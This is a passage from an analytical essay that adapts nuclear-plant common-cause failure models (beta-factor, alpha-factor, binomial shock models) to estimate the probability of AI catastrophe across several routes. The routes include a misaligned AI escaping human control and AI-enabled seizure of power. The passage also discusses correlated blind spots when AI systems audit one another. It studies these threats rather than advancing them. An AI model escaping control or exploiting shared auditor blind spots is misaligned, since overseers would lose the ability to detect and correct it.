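Routes also differ from one another more than backup pumps do. The NRC's 2025 handbook notes that standard common-cause models assume all components in a group are equally reliable, and it advises analysts not to group components that need different failure data. For full defeaters, using c instead of β in the formula avoids this problem. Suppose one route is open with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.1, and a full defeater is present with probability 0.2. The defeater accounts for 40% of the first route's probability of being blocked and 22% of the second's, so no single β fits both. If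 the defeater is absent, the first route is blocked with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and the second with probability 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The probability that both are blocked is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.875 = 0.4625, so the probability of catastrophe is about 54%, compared with 55% under independence.

Partial defeaters are harder to model, because β alone cannot describe how many routes a condition blocks. Two models can give the same joint failure probabilities for every pair of components but different ones for larger groups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares repair policies for networks under 31 models of component failure, all calibrated to the same beta factor for pairs. In some of these models, a shock can disable only a subset of the components.

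### Why the engineering shortcut fails

The formula used for the pumps, βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ, is an approximation. Engineers routinely use it, and the three-component formula in the NRC's 2025 handbook reduces to it if every shared cause disables the whole group. For the two pumps, its result differs from that of the exact formula by less than one part in ten thousand.

It fails for routes. With five routes, q = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the shortcut gives

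0.1 × 0.8 + (0.9 × 0.8)⁵ = 0.08 + 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.273

as the probability that all are blocked, and therefore a 73% probability of catastrophe. The exact figure is 65%. The shortcut's answer is also higher than the 67% for independent routes, which is impossible because a full defeater makes the routes associated.

The error comes from the 0.72. It is the probability that a route is blocked *and* there is no defeater, so it already includes the 0.92 probability that no defeater holds. Multiplying five such numbers together includes the 0.92 five times. But the routes don't each have a separate chance of escaping the defeater, because it is either absent for all of them or present for all of them. The 0.92 should appear once, so the exact second term is the shortcut's second term divided by 0.92 four times:

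0.72⁵ / 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.270

Adding 0.08 gives 0.350, the correct probability that all five are blocked. In general, the divisor is (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹. For the two pumps it is 0.999, so power-plant analysts can ignore it. The shortcut is safe when c is small enough to keep the divisor close to 1, but defeaters worth arguing about are rarely that improbable.

Raising 0.72 to the fifth power also misstates the risk from a single route. It treats each route as having its own cause of blockage with a probability of 0.72, independent of a defeater with a probability of 0.08. Both would sometimes occur, so the route would be blocked with a probability of 1 − 0.28 × 0.92, or 74%, instead of the original 80%. The shortcut therefore makes each route more dangerous, because it would be open 26% of the time instead of 20%.

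The shortcut's wrong answers may look plausible. For these five routes, its result exceeds the independent figure of 67% when β is between 0 and about 0.37, with a peak of 73.5% near β = 0.16. Above that range, the result satisfies the rule for associated routes but is still too high. At β = 0.5, for example, it is 59% instead of the correct 52%. The two formulas agree again only near β = 1, where the defeater accounts for almost every blocked route.

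### Two readings of a route estimate

Suppose someone estimates that each of five routes has a 20% chance of being open, and that a full defeater has a 10% chance of holding. For misalignment routes, the defeater might be that alignment is easy. One reader of Soares's post put the probability of that below 10%. The 20% could be either a marginal probability or one conditional on alignment being hard.

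| Meaning of the 20% | Chance a route is open if there is no defeater | Marginal chance a route is open | Catastrophe, 5 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It averages over the defeater | 22.2% | 20% | 64% |
| It assumes the defeater is absent | 20% | 18% | 61% |

The estimates in the first row already include the 10% chance that alignment is easy, so the formula divides 0.2 by 0.9 to get the chance that a route is open when alignment is hard. The estimates in the second row leave out that chance. If alignment is hard, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five independent routes is open, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 61% overall.

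Treating a marginal estimate as a conditional one counts the defeater twice. The 20% already accounts for the chance of easy alignment, and multiplying by 0.9 accounts for it again, so the total comes out as 61% when it should be 64%. Treating a conditional estimate as a marginal one leaves the defeater out of the individual routes. Each stays at 20% when it should drop to 18%, and the total comes out as 64% when it should be 61%.

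Skipping the adjustment and treating the routes as independent gives 67%, which is wrong even if the estimates already take the defeater into account. Such estimates are marginal, so the calculation includes the defeater's effect on each route, but not the fact that it blocks all the routes on the same occasions. If the estimates are conditional instead, the calculation leaves the defeater out altogether.

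The two readings differ by only about four percentage points in this example, but the gap grows with the defeater's probability. If c is 0.5, the total is 46% for marginal estimates and 34% for conditional ones. The gap shrinks as the list of routes gets longer, because at least one route will almost certainly be open if there is no defeater. With twenty routes and c still at 0.5, both readings give about 50%, which is the maximum possible, 1 − c.

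We can tell whether someone's estimate is marginal or conditional by asking what it would be if the defeater were known to be absent. A marginal estimate should go up, while a conditional one should stay the same. Sometimes arithmetic is enough to tell, because a route can be open only if there is no full defeater, so its marginal probability of being open cannot exceed 1 − c. If someone gives a full defeater an 85% chance of holding, that limit is 15%. If they also give the route a 20% chance of being open, either the 20% is conditional or the two estimates contradict each other.

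Nuclear analysts have to avoid the same kind of double counting. The NRC's 1988 procedures reproduce guidelines that participants in a benchmark exercise had agreed on. Under these guidelines, analysts who can identify the cause of a multiple failure should give it its own event in the fault tree. This includes human errors in the steps of a written procedure, so the faulty calibration of the two pumps would get its own event. β and similar parameters cover causes that analysts can't identify or that would take too much work to model separately. Under the guidelines, analysts should also record how they treated each cause. If β came from records that include calibration errors, and the fault tree also has a calibration event, the analysis counts those errors twice.

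The equivalent for AI is to give named defeaters their own probabilities and add an allowance only for unnamed ones. If easy alignment has a probability of 10% and the unnamed full defeaters together have an independent probability of 5%, then c is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. An allowance covering every defeater would count easy alignment twice.

### Borrowing β from hardware

Well-designed hardware typically has a β of 1 to 10%. For the five routes, a β of 1% gives a 67% probability of catastrophe, the same to the nearest percentage point as if the routes were independent, and a β of 10% gives 65%. Someone who took β from engineering would therefore conclude that defeaters hardly matter, almost regardless of which defeater they considered.

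That conclusion would come from the value of β borrowed from hardware. Since c = βq and q is 0.8, a β of 1 to 10% gives a full defeater a probability of 0.8 to 8%. A defeater with a probability of 30% has a β of 37.5%, far above the range for hardware. When each route is individually unlikely to be open, q is close to 1 and β is almost the same as c. Choosing β for such a list therefore amounts to choosing the probability of a full defeater, which is what the two sides disagree about.

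Hardware also has a low β because engineers deliberately remove coupling factors from redundant equipment. The NRC's 1988 procedures give the example of three pumps that each need monthly maintenance, where the plant services them a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. A mistake on the first pump will probably be found before anyone repeats it on the third. The procedures also mention keeping redundant equipment physically apart, which protects it from some shared hazards. Nobody has arranged the routes to AI catastrophe so that different things would block them, and many proposed conditions, such as a long stall in AI progress, would affect many routes at once.

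Even within nuclear power, the NRC doesn't assume that common-cause parameters carry over unchanged from one group of components to another. Some of its plant models extend the parameters to similar equipment in neighbouring reactors on the same site. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in more than one reactor. Under the 2025 handbook, analysts therefore multiply the parameters by 0.1 when applying them across reactors, until better estimates are available. The borrowed figures were too high in that case, but they could easily be too low for routes to AI catastrophe, and there is no record of past events to base a correction on.

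Experience with hardware can also make it hard to judge how strong a given β is. For any two components in the model, the correlation between their failures is

β(1 − q) / (1 − βq)

For the pumps, with β = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the correlation is 0.099, so an engineer can treat β and the correlation as nearly equal. For routes with q = 0.8, a β of 0.1 gives a correlation of only 0.02. Someone who believed the routes had a correlation of 0.1 would need a β of about 0.36, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 58%. Entering 0.1 as β would instead give 65%.

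Anyone who borrows a value of β is also judging the combined probability of all full defeaters, including ones they have never considered. Suppose someone takes β = 0.05 from a pump and applies it to five routes that are each blocked 80% of the time. They are then assuming a 4% probability (0.05 × 0.8) that something blocks all five routes, whether that is easy alignment, a lasting stall in AI, effective regulation or anything else.

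## The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models

A shared cause often disables only some of the components. A technician may set two of four pumps wrongly before someone notices, or a flood may reach only the pumps on the lowest floor. The beta-factor model cannot represent such events, because in it every shared cause disables the whole group. The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models add parameters for causes that disable two components, three components and so on, so they can describe partial defeaters as well as full ones.

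### From β to γ and δ

Suppose pump A, one of a group of four, has failed. The multiple Greek letter model uses three conditional probabilities to describe how many other pumps the same cause disabled:

- **β** is the probability that the cause also disabled at least one other pump.
- **γ** is the probability that it disabled at least two others, given that it disabled at least one.
- **δ** is the probability that it disabled all three others, given that it disabled at least two.

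Each further pump in the group would need one more letter.

An analyst who puts this into a fault tree needs the probability of each basic event, meaning a single cause that disables one particular set of pumps and no others. Let Q_k be the probability of such an event for a particular set of k pumps. With Q_t as the total probability that a pump fails, the four values are

Q₁ = (1 − β)Q_t

Q₂ = β(1 − γ)Q_t / 3

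Q₃ = βγ(1 − δ)Q_t / 3

Q₄ = βγδQ_t

The products multiply conditional probabilities. For Q₄, the cause must reach a second pump (β), then a third (γ), then the fourth (δ).

The thirds come from counting sets. If the cause disables A and exactly one other pump, the pair could be AB, AC or AD. The model treats the pumps as interchangeable, so each pair gets a third of the probability. If the cause disables A and exactly two others, the set could be ABC, ABD or ACD, and the same division applies. A belongs to only one set of one pump and one set of four, so Q₁ and Q₄ need no division. Adding up every event that includes A gives back the total:

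Q_t = Q₁ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₃ + Q₄

If γ and δ both equal 1, then Q₂ and Q₃ are zero and the beta-factor model returns.

### Counting events instead of component failures

The alpha-factor model assigns probabilities to the same basic events but is based on counts of failure events rather than component failures. α_k is the fraction of failure events in a group that disable exactly k components. A cause that disables four pumps therefore counts once towards the alpha factors and four times towards the multiple Greek letter parameters.

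The NRC's NUREG/CR-5485 gives generic alpha factors of 0.950, 0.0213, 0.0101 and 0.0186 for a group of four components. The table applies them to a hypothetical 10,000 failure events.

| Pumps disabled by the event | Events | Share of events (α_k) | Component failures | Share of component failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95.0% | 9,500 | 86.6% |
| 2 | 213 | 2.1% | 426 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 101 | 1.0% | 303 | 2.8% |
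| 4 | 186 | 1.9% | 744 | 6.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 10,973 | 100% |

Only 5% of the events have a shared cause, but those events account for 1,473 of the 10,973 component failures, so β is 0.134. Of those failures, 1,047 come from events that disabled at least three pumps, so γ is 0.711. Of those 1,047, 744 come from events that disabled all four, so δ is also 0.711. Using the 5% as β would understate the fraction of failures that come from shared causes by more than half.

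In symbols, the conversion for four components is

β = (2α₂ + 3α₃ + 4α₄) / α_t

γ = (3α₃ + 4α₄) / (2α₂ + 3α₃ + 4α₄)

δ = 4α₄ / (3α₃ + 4α₄)

where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + 4α₄ is the average number of components that an event disables, 1.0973 in this case. To convert in the other direction, an analyst calculates the Q's from the Greek letters, multiplies each by the number of sets of that size (four single pumps, six pairs, four triples and one set of four), and divides by the sum of the results.

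The analyst can also go straight from the alpha factors to the basic events. For a group of n components that technicians test together, known as non-staggered testing,

Q_k = k / C(n − 1, k − 1) × (α_k / α_t) × Q_t

The product kα_k / α_t is the share of component failures that occur in events of size k, shown in the table's last column. C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k components that include a given one, which is 1, 3, 3 and 1 for four components. Dividing by it splits that share equally among those sets, as the thirds did. The generic values give Q₁ = 0.866Q_t, Q₂ = 0.0129Q_t, Q₃ = 0.0092Q_t and Q₄ = 0.068Q_t.

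The two models lead to the same probabilities, so the choice between them depends on which parameters are easier to estimate. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, favour alpha factors because analysts can estimate them directly from failures found in tests. Each event belongs to one size category, so the analyst counts the events in each category and divides by the total. The Greek letters are shares of component failures, and these failures don't occur independently of one another. The 744 failures in the table's fourth row come from only 186 events, so an analyst who treated them as 744 independent observations would be too confident about γ and δ. The NRC's own plant risk models use alpha factors, according to a feasibility study by the Idaho National Laboratory (INL).

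### Why one number is too few

With the generic values, the probability that one cause disables all four pumps is 0.068Q_t. A beta-factor model with the same β of 0.134 would give 0.134Q_t, about twice as high. The ratio is 1/(γδ), so it is larger when shared causes more often disable only some of the pumps. Krcal and Bäckström list five sets of alpha factors for groups of four, taken from an earlier source. Converting them shows that a beta-factor model would overstate the probability of total failure by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5.

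The direction of the error also varies. Some plants need more than one of their four pumps to work, so they can fail while some pumps are still running. The table gives the probability that one shared cause disables enough pumps for the plant to fail.

| Pumps the plant needs | Failures that disable the plant | Generic alpha factors | Beta-factor model, β = 0.134 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 4 | 0.068Q_t | 0.134Q_t |
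| 2 | Any 3 or more | 0.105Q_t | 0.134Q_t |
| 3 | Any 2 or more | 0.182Q_t | 0.134Q_t |

The beta-factor model overstates the danger to a plant that needs only one pump and understates it for a plant that needs three. Changing β would correct one row and make another worse.

An argument from many routes corresponds to the table's first row, where the beta-factor model overstates the chance of total failure.

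### Test schedules

The formula for Q_k depends on how technicians test the components. In staggered testing, they test one pump at a time, spread over the schedule, and test the others straight away only if that pump fails. A cause that disables four pumps can then come to light at any of four tests in each cycle, while a fault in a single pump can come to light at only one. Records from staggered tests therefore contain relatively more of the large events. The staggered formula removes this excess by leaving out the factor of k:

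Q_k = α_k Q_t / C(n − 1, k − 1)

With the generic alpha factors, this gives a Q₄ of 0.0186Q_t instead of 0.068Q_t, which is 3.6 times lower.

Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, points out that the US failure data generally don't record which kind of testing revealed a failure. He compares the result to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on how one picks the chord. For pairs of emergency diesel generators, he uses an α₂ of 0.00868 and a total probability of 0.00222 that a generator fails to start. With these values, the non-staggered formula gives a probability of about 0.000038 that a shared cause stops both generators, and the staggered formula gives about 0.000019. (Degonish's table lists 0.000019 for both, apparently because the non-staggered calculation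 drops the factor of k.) Generators are one of the clearer cases, because plant rules require staggered tests and a prompt check of the other generator when one fails.

Krcal and Bäckström warn of a related mistake. Some software tracks each test through time and already lowers the probability of a shared failure whenever a component passes. Using the staggered formula in such software counts the benefit of the same tests twice.

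Estimates for routes to AI catastrophe usually cover all the routes over the same period. This resembles an emergency in which a plant needs every pump to run at once. Non-staggered tests are meant to represent that situation, so the formula with the factor of k is the appropriate one.

### Four routes and their defeaters

Consider four routes to catastrophe:

- **Loss of control:** a misaligned AI system escapes human control and takes power or kills people in pursuit of its own goals.
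- **Pathogen release:** someone uses AI to design or produce a pathogen and releases it.
- **Gradual loss of influence:** people hand over more and more work and decisions to AI until they can no longer steer their economies and governments.
- **Seizure of power:** a small group uses AI to take over a state, or several, without needing the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

The table sorts some possible defeaters by the routes they would block. The sorting is illustrative and rests on judgement, not data.

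| Defeater | Loss of control | Pathogen release | Gradual loss of influence | Seizure of power | Routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting capability plateau | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Easy alignment | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Strong checks on political power | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Better biosecurity | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. A plateau blocks all four routes only if progress stops below the ability each one requires, and helping to make a pathogen may require less ability than overpowering humanity. Easy alignment would prevent AI systems from pursuing goals of their own, but it might not prevent a gradual loss of human influence. Every company could get what it asks of its AI while people as a whole lose their jobs and their say in politics.

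In the models' terms, a plateau belongs to Q₄, easy alignment to Q₂, and biosecurity and checks on power to Q₁. But the formulas don't carry over directly, because they add the probabilities of a component's separate causes, which works when two causes rarely act at once. With four routes that are each blocked 80% of the time, the generic alpha factors would give the fifteen basic events probabilities that sum to 2.9. The events therefore can't be mutually exclusive, and the calculation has to allow for overlaps, as the exact formula for the beta-factor model did.

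Suppose each route has a marginal probability of 0.2 of being open, a plateau has a probability of 0.1, and easy alignment has a probability of 0.3. These numbers are invented, and the two defeaters are independent. A pathogen release or a seizure of power can happen only if there is no plateau, so each must be blocked for reasons of its own with a probability of 1 − 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.778. Those reasons include biosecurity in one case and checks on power in the other. Loss of control and gradual loss of influence also require alignment to be hard, so the corresponding figure for them is 1 − 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.7), or 0.683. The probability that all four are blocked is

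0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.683²) × 0.778² ≈ 0.441

which leaves a 55.9% probability of catastrophe. The next table compares this with other assumptions about the same four routes. Each route is still open 20% of the time in every row.

| Assumption about shared causes | All four blocked | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the routes are independent | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| A plateau blocks all four routes | 42.9% | 57.1% |
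| A plateau blocks all four, and easy alignment blocks two | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| A plateau and easy alignment each block all four | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Easy alignment lowers the total by 1.2 percentage points if it blocks two routes and by 7.8 if it blocks all four. Blocking two routes has a much smaller effect because the pathogen and power-seizure routes can still lead to catastrophe unless something else blocks them. A fairly high probability of easy alignment is therefore a strong objection to the argument from many routes only if every route on the list depends on misalignment.

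Easy alignment, better biosecurity and strong checks on power are partial defeaters that would together block all four routes. But if they were independent and each had a probability of 0.3, the probability of all three holding would be only 2.7%. Such a combination would matter much only if the defeaters had high probabilities or a shared cause, such as unusually competent governments that both fund biosecurity and protect their institutions.

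### The symmetry assumption

The Greek letter and alpha-factor models use the same Q₂ for every pair in a group. This suits four identical pumps in one room, but easy alignment affects only two of the four routes, loss of control and gradual loss of influence. A symmetric model can represent this link only by spreading it over all six pairs, which gives each pair its own shared cause with a probability of 0.05 instead of giving one pair a shared cause with a probability of 0.3.

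With these numbers, spreading the link evenly across all pairs barely changes the probability of catastrophe, which rises from 55.9% to 56.2%. The difference grows with the strength of the link. If easy alignment has a probability of 0.7 and nothing else changes, the probability of catastrophe is 50.8% when the link connects the right pair and 55.1% when the model spreads it evenly. One strong link makes it much more likely that both of its routes are blocked together, whereas six weak links rarely block more than a pair at a time.

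Assuming symmetry is more misleading when someone uses what they learn about one route to estimate the probability of another. Suppose we learn that the loss-of-control route is open, which means there is no plateau and alignment is not easy. If the prior probability of easy alignment was 0.3, the probability that people gradually lose their influence rises from 20% to 32%, while the probability of a pathogen release rises from 20% to only 22%. The symmetric version gives 23% for both, so anyone using it to decide which danger to focus on next would miss the connection that easy alignment creates between loss of control and the gradual loss of influence.

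Like the beta-factor model, these models assume equally reliable components, so analysts generally put generators that need different failure data in separate groups. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* acknowledges that separating them understates the risk, since they may still share a maintenance crew or a building. Grouping generators of different designs overstates the risk if the difference in design protects one from a cause that disables the other.

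Engineers have tried to represent uneven links by putting the same component in several groups. The NRC staff describe a site with two reactors and five diesel generators of two makes. Its risk models contained seven overlapping groups, including one for all five generators, one for the three from one manufacturer, and one for the two from the other. With overlapping groups, a model can count the same shared failure more than once. The staff recommended that each reactor's model have a single group containing that reactor's two generators and the backup generator that both reactors share. A group could include both makes because the models use the same failure data for each.

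Different types of equipment can also fail together because they have a similar part. In 1998, the packing (the material that seals a pump's shaft) failed on two auxiliary feedwater pumps at one plant, although one pump ran on a motor and the other on a steam turbine. The NRC staff nevertheless advise against adding a separate event for such cases, because the data are so scarce that the extra uncertainty would outweigh the benefit. Routes to AI catastrophe that look very different may likewise share a step. A pathogen release and a seizure of power might both depend on someone stealing a powerful model, so good security at AI companies could block both.

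A fully asymmetric model gives each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of n components its own probability. For four routes, it has fifteen basic events: four for single routes, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four. A symmetric model of the same group needs only four numbers, Q_t and three Greek letters. For ten routes, the asymmetric model needs 1,023 numbers and the symmetric model needs 10. For twenty routes, they need more than a million and 20, respectively. Even with decades of failure records, the NRC staff consider groups that span several plant systems too large and complex for the existing models.

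However, most of those sets would have a probability of zero, because nobody can name a condition that blocks exactly those routes. Listing the defeaters and marking which routes each one blocks is less work. The calculation for the four routes used one probability for each route, one for a plateau and one for easy alignment, which makes six numbers instead of fifteen. With ten routes and five shared defeaters, it would use fifteen numbers and fifty yes-or-no judgements.

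Several newer engineering methods also begin with causes. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* (O'Connor and Mosleh) notes that the standard model relies on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. That ratio combines all the causes in the records, so it can't show what would change if a plant removed one of them. The INL study considers two alternatives for the NRC's plant models. The partial alpha factor model represents particular coupling factors, such as shared maintenance or a shared location. The general dependency model can handle non-identical components and uses a network of conditional probabilities, with separate parameters for how often a cause arises, how easily it disables a component, and how strongly the components are coupled. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines another approach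 that builds failure causes into the parameters.

The general dependency model is the closest match for the routes, since it could give easy alignment an 80% chance of blocking one route and a 30% chance of blocking another. But with four routes and six defeaters, it would require estimating up to 24 such chances, plus six probabilities for the defeaters themselves, compared with fifteen numbers in the fully asymmetric model. The yes-or-no table removes the need to estimate the 24 chances, on the assumption that a defeater always blocks the routes marked against it.

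The alpha factors and Greek letters cannot be negative, so these models also leave out conditions that block some routes and open others, such as a ban that drives open research into secret military programmes. The analyst has to model such a condition explicitly, with a separate effect on each route.

Symmetry is easier to defend for causes that nobody has identified. An analyst who has named every defeater they can think of, and wants an allowance for the rest, has no reason to link one pair of routes more strongly than another. They could match each named defeater to the routes it would block, then divide the allowance among the pairs, the triples and the full set of routes, treating groups of the same size alike. They would still have to choose the full set's share, which limits the probability of catastrophe however many routes are listed.

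## Shock models and failures with no shared part

The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models split failures according to how many components failed together. A shock model instead describes the event behind the failures and its effect on each component, so it can represent full and leaky defeaters separately. Components can also fail together without any shared part or identifiable event, because they all face the same difficult conditions.

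### Lethal and nonlethal shocks

In the binomial failure rate model, each component can fail by itself, with probability Q_I. A nonlethal shock, such as a power surge, occurs with probability Q_SH and disables each component with probability ρ, independently of the others. A lethal shock, such as a fire that destroys the whole pump room, occurs with probability Q_LS and disables them all. When these probabilities are small, a component's total failure probability is approximately

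Q_t = Q_I + ρQ_SH + Q_LS

which is also the total in PTC's *Binomial Failure Rate Model*, a help page for reliability software. The word "binomial" refers to the nonlethal shocks. The chance that one of them disables exactly k of n components is

C(n, k) × ρᵏ × (1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The original model had only nonlethal shocks, which tend to fit failure data badly on their own. For example, the NRC's generic alpha factors for four pumps imply 213 double, 101 triple and 186 quadruple failures per 10,000 events. A ρ of about 0.42 gives the right ratio of double to triple failures, but only about 18 quadruple failures instead of 186. A ρ of about 0.88 gives the right ratio of triple to quadruple failures, but only about 21 double failures instead of 213. Adding about 168 lethal shocks to nonlethal ones with a ρ of 0.42 fits all three numbers.

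Those nonlethal shocks would also disable a single pump about 200 times and no pump about 70 times. Maintenance records would list the 200 among ordinary single failures and leave out the 70, so analysts have to infer how often nonlethal shocks occur.

The model has four parameters for a group of any size, while the alpha-factor model needs another for each added component. If a fifth pump is added and is as exposed as the other four, a nonlethal shock disables all five with probability ρ⁵. Lagos and Ávila treat the binomial failure rate and lethal-shock models as special cases of a model by Marshall and Olkin, in which each shock disables some set of components at once.

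A full defeater corresponds to a lethal shock, and its probability, c, corresponds to Q_LS. A leaky defeater corresponds to a nonlethal shock, and ρ is the chance that it blocks any given route. Only a full defeater caps the total probability of catastrophe when the list of routes is long, so someone who thinks a condition would "probably" block every route needs to say whether they mean that the condition might not hold, or that it might hold and still fail to block individual routes.

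Partial defeaters don't correspond to either kind of shock. Easy alignment, for example, would block the same two of the four routes every time. A nonlethal shock with a ρ of 0.5 would also block two routes on average, but which routes it blocked would be random, and one time in sixteen it would block all four.

### Inputs that are hard for every program

Engineers looking for common causes usually begin with what the components share. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this approach to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They list what the auditor and the audited system have in common, such as the underlying model, the tools and the hosting, and assign each shared item a probability of making both miss the same fault. If the two systems share nothing, the correlation between their misses is zero in this model. Ghanem and Al-Bander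 concede that this is only an assumption, because reviewers with no shared component will still miss the same hard cases.

The theory behind that concession comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs run side by side and vote on the answer. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) models what happens if the teams work independently but some inputs are harder to handle than others.

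Let θ be the difficulty of an input, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is q, the marginal probability that a program fails. On any particular input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = q² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

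Suppose nine inputs in ten are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones. Each program's failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as for each of the two pumps. Two programs fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, which is ten times the 0.0001 expected under independence and close to the 0.00108 for the pumps with the faulty calibration procedure. An analyst who had only these figures could easily attribute the joint failures to a shared part instead of the hard inputs.

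The two cases differ when a third component is added. Three programs all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001, a tenth of the figure for two, whereas a third pump calibrated from the same faulty procedure would leave the probability of total failure at about 0.001. Adding programs keeps lowering the probability of total failure as long as every input has a θ below 1. If every possible program fails on some inputs, that probability can't fall below the chance of receiving one of those inputs, just as it can't fall below the chance of a lethal shock.

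Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allowed the teams to use deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms. An input may then be hard for method A and easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = q_A × q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. In the example, if only half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the two programs fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. If none are, the programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

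### The experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without collaborating. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

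The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and most of the others got more than 99.9% of the inputs right. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on a few inputs as many as eight failed. Ghanem and Al-Bander say such joint failures were far more frequent than independence predicts. The teams had shared no code, so the joint failures had to come from the specification, the problem itself, or the way the students had learned to program.

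Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues disputed the result, arguing that the experiment's development process was not rigorous enough and that stricter rules and testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. They had claimed only that engineers should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, not that the technique was useless.

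The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the overlap in a well-run project than on its existence. Better testing lowers θ, perhaps a great deal, but failures would be independent only if it made every input equally difficult. Still, one small program written by students is a poor guide to the size of the overlap elsewhere.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Large language models let researchers repeat this kind of experiment with hundreds of systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed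 on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities such as a shared company.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together. Two models might rarely be wrong on the same question but give the same wrong answer whenever that happens. The common-cause calculation requires the probability that both fail, whether or not their wrong answers match.

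A hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to that quantity. Several firms used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. An applicant therefore had a 75% chance of rejection by any one firm. If 20 firms had decided independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% received none.

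Errors account for only part of the overlap, since some firms probably drew the same model from the 20 available, and a truly unqualified applicant should be rejected everywhere. The 20% is also consistent with different forms of dependence. Every model might always reject the same fifth of applicants, or each model might reject a certain quarter of them 99% of the time. With 20 firms, both cases produce about the same result, but with several hundred, almost everyone in the second group would get an interview somewhere.

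Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured how often nine language models from seven families were wrong together. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

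A shared maker explains little of this correlation. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The gap was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling for online shops, where the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Choosing models from different companies therefore seems to reduce the dependence only partly, by an amount that varies with the task.

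Li tested whether the dependence came from using the same model or from the difficulty of the material. Six open models did a two-stage task, identifying the general type of an attack in network traffic and then its specific variant. Li compared the errors when one model did both stages, when different models did them, and when the results of the two stages came from unrelated pieces of traffic.

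| Dataset | Same model | Different models | Unrelated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |

On the first dataset, switching to a different model barely changed the correlation, but breaking the link between the pieces of traffic removed it. Li concludes that some traffic was hard for every model at both stages. On the second dataset, the correlation was almost zero.

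An earlier version of Li's test produced an average correlation of 0.78. Li traced this to the second stage's label, which was just another name for the first stage's. A list of routes contains the same mistake if it counts "AI escapes control" and "AI disempowers humanity" separately when both describe the same events. The two will then appear almost perfectly correlated, and the list will have one fewer distinct route than it seems to.

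Kohli's results seem to conflict with Li's explanation, but the two define difficulty differently. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people accounts for only a small part of the dependence. Li's test would count a sentence as hard if it was hard for models that learned from similar text, even if it was easy for people.

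The θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers both cases, because it depends only on how often programs fail, not why. Li's result rules out a large effect from using the same model twice, but it doesn't show that the difficulty lies in the traffic. All six models were trained further on the same labelled data, a coupling factor that switching models would not remove.

### Effective votes and the number of routes

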